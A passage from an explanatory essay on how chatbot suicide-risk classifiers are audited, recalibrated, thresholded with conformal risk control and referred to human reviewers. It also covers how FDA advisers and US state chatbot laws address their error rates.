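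Audits also raise privacy problems. Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, points out that privacy laws in Washington and Connecticut protect even an algorithm's inference about a user's mental state. One option is for someone other than the company to hold the data. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a March 2026 workshop where participants wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversations and make them available to researchers. That third party could also carry out audits.

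### Recalibration

A classifier's scores become less accurate as its users and their language change, but the number of flags is a poor way to detect such changes. If the share of users at risk doubled to 0.3%, the looser setting would flag 12,670 people a week instead of 11,335, a rise of only 12%, but the number of at-risk users missed would double to 300. If specificity fell from 99% to 98%, flags would rise to 21,320 without any increase in risk. A manager watching only the totals would probably ignore the first change and might mistake the second for a sharp rise in suicide risk.

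To recalibrate, the team labels recent conversations from across the range of scores and fits a new curve that converts each score to the share of people at risk at that score. The sample must include unflagged people, weighted as in the audit. If only the prevalence has changed, the team can instead multiply everyone's odds by roughly the factor by which prevalence changed. For example, if prevalence doubles, an old score of 1% now means a risk of about 2%, so a review cut-off of 2% should fall to 1% on the old scale.

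The team should do this on a schedule and after every change to the classifier or the chatbot. The FDA's advisers also asked for continuing performance checks because developers update these models often. One speaker, the developer of a therapy chatbot, proposed that companies run the checks and the FDA audit the process.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

A classifier can abstain and pass a case to a person, as it does above the review threshold. The invented service never contacts a third party based on the score alone, however high it is. If a person scores 20% and the reviewer does not confirm the risk, the probability falls to about 5%, and the service should not contact anyone.

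The team also has to decide what happens when no reviewer is free, because leaving a case unreviewed all night in effect dismisses it. A reasonable default is to show crisis resources immediately, review the highest-scoring cases first, and send a case to an on-call clinician if it has waited too long.

A classifier can give a dangerous message a low score because its training data included few messages like it. For example, if the data contained little teenage slang, a dangerous message in slang may score 0.1%. Conversations unlike the training data should go to a person despite their scores, or at least appear often in audits. Similarly, the FDA's advisers wanted devices that diagnose and treat depression without a clinician to stop or escalate care when they detect "uncertainty or high risk".

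Sometimes the best person to ask about suicide risk is the user. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Question, Persuade, Refer, a method that trains ordinary people to ask someone directly about suicide and guide them to help, and report a suggestion that chatbots could do the same. Suppose 70% of people at risk and 2% of others would answer yes. A yes would raise a 1% risk to 26%, and a no would lower it to 0.3%, without any staff time. But people who fear a police visit have a reason to say no, so a no should not cancel a review that a high score has already triggered.

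### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a way of choosing a threshold that guarantees a limit on the average error. To limit misses, the team collects conversations from *n* people known to be at risk, none of which the classifier saw in training. It decides on the highest miss rate it will accept, α, and picks the highest threshold at which

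(misses among the *n* people + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

With 200 people and an α of 10%, the threshold may miss at most 19 of them. The extra 1 allows for the uncertainty of a small sample by counting the next person as a miss. With fewer than nine people, even a threshold that missed no one would fail the test, so the team would have to flag everyone.

If future users at risk resemble those in the sample, the service will miss the next one with a probability of at most 10%, averaged over the samples the team might have drawn. This holds even if the scores are badly calibrated. But the 10% limit applies to the average across people too, so a service could meet it while missing 55% of one tenth of the people at risk, such as those who write in slang, and 5% of the rest. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so the team still has to check that its reviewers can handle them.

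Wrong labels weaken the guarantee because it applies to people *labelled* at risk, some of whom are not. Suppose the team uses the majority vote from the example above, so that 23% of the people in its sample are not at risk, and the classifier gives them the same low scores as other people not at risk. To flag 90% of the sample, the classifier would have to flag about 56% of these people even if it caught every true case. The guarantee would hold, but the same threshold would flag more than half of the service's million users, too many for the service to use it.

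Errors that the raters and the classifier share have the opposite effect. Suppose the raters recognise only the more obvious half of the people at risk, and the classifier misses 10% of that half and 50% of the other half. The sample shows a miss rate of 10%, but the true rate is 30%. The team would see the same 10% guarantee in both situations and could not tell from the sample which one it was in. A small sample labelled from clinical interviews would be safer than a large one labelled from messages. Fifty people are enough for an α of 10%, which allows up to four misses.

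### What guidance and law require

Neither the Partnership on AI nor the FDA's advisers nor California's first companion-chatbot law specifies an acceptable error rate.

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) lists risk assessment among the problems companies still face, and warns that any assessment has low predictive power for real-world suicide and self-harm. Participants at the March workshop broadly agreed that AI companies measuring their own systems against their own rubrics is not enough, and they made shared benchmarks a near-term priority. A benchmark could give every company the same labels, but each would still have to choose its own cost ratio.

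The FDA's advisers came closer by asking for trials of AI therapy devices to measure "false-negative rates for safety events". FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) also says that statistical analyses should consider false negatives and adverse events. The advisers set no maximum for misses and did not ask for trials to measure false alarms as well, although one speaker told them that people often ignore frequent alerts. Their advice covered medical devices, such as a prescription chatbot for depression, and the chair excluded general-purpose AI tools at the start of the meeting.

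State laws do cover consumer chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a commission of the Virginia legislature, counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. Hanson found that laws in nearly a dozen states require companion chatbots to detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer users to crisis services, but none sets a threshold for ending a conversation. New York's law, in force since November 2025 according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. Connecticut will require "clinical best practices and expertise". JCOTS notes that without a technical rule-making agency, no one is responsible for clarifying such phrases.

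California's SB 243, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" without defining them. From July 2027, companies must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. That number is a poor measure of accuracy. The invented service shows crisis resources to 31,400 users a week, including 1,470 of the 1,500 at risk. If it picked 31,400 users at random, it would report the same total but reach only about 47 of those at risk. A referral count alone therefore cannot measure the safeguards' real-world impact, although Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* says that Oregon's referral data will let the state do so.

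A newer California law, SB 1119, regulates the action with the highest threshold in the example. Companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and may be liable if they fail to act (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes notifying the parent within 12 hours after a connected child's account shows a "substantial risk" of harm. "Substantial" could mean a 2% risk or a 50% risk, and fear of lawsuits will push companies towards the bottom of that range. The law also requires independent audits. The audit reports will be confidential, but the attorney general will publish an annual report starting in 2028 (GovBuddy, 2026, *SB 1119*).

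A law that attaches a drastic action to a vague trigger can cause many false reports. Virginia's SB 796, which the legislature sent for further study instead of passing, would have required companies to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours if a user showed signs of a mental-health crisis. If "signs" meant a flag at the looser setting, the invented service would make 11,335 such reports a week, 88% of them about people who were not at risk.

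A company could meet a legal maximum miss rate by flagging everyone, or by choosing a labelling rule under which its filter catches 90% of at-risk cases instead of 10%. Lawmakers could instead require each company to publish its definition of "at risk", its rule for combining raters, the number of people it flags for each action, the share of flags its reviewers confirm, and the size and result of its latest audit of unflagged conversations. Outsiders could then estimate both error rates and argue about the ratio between them.
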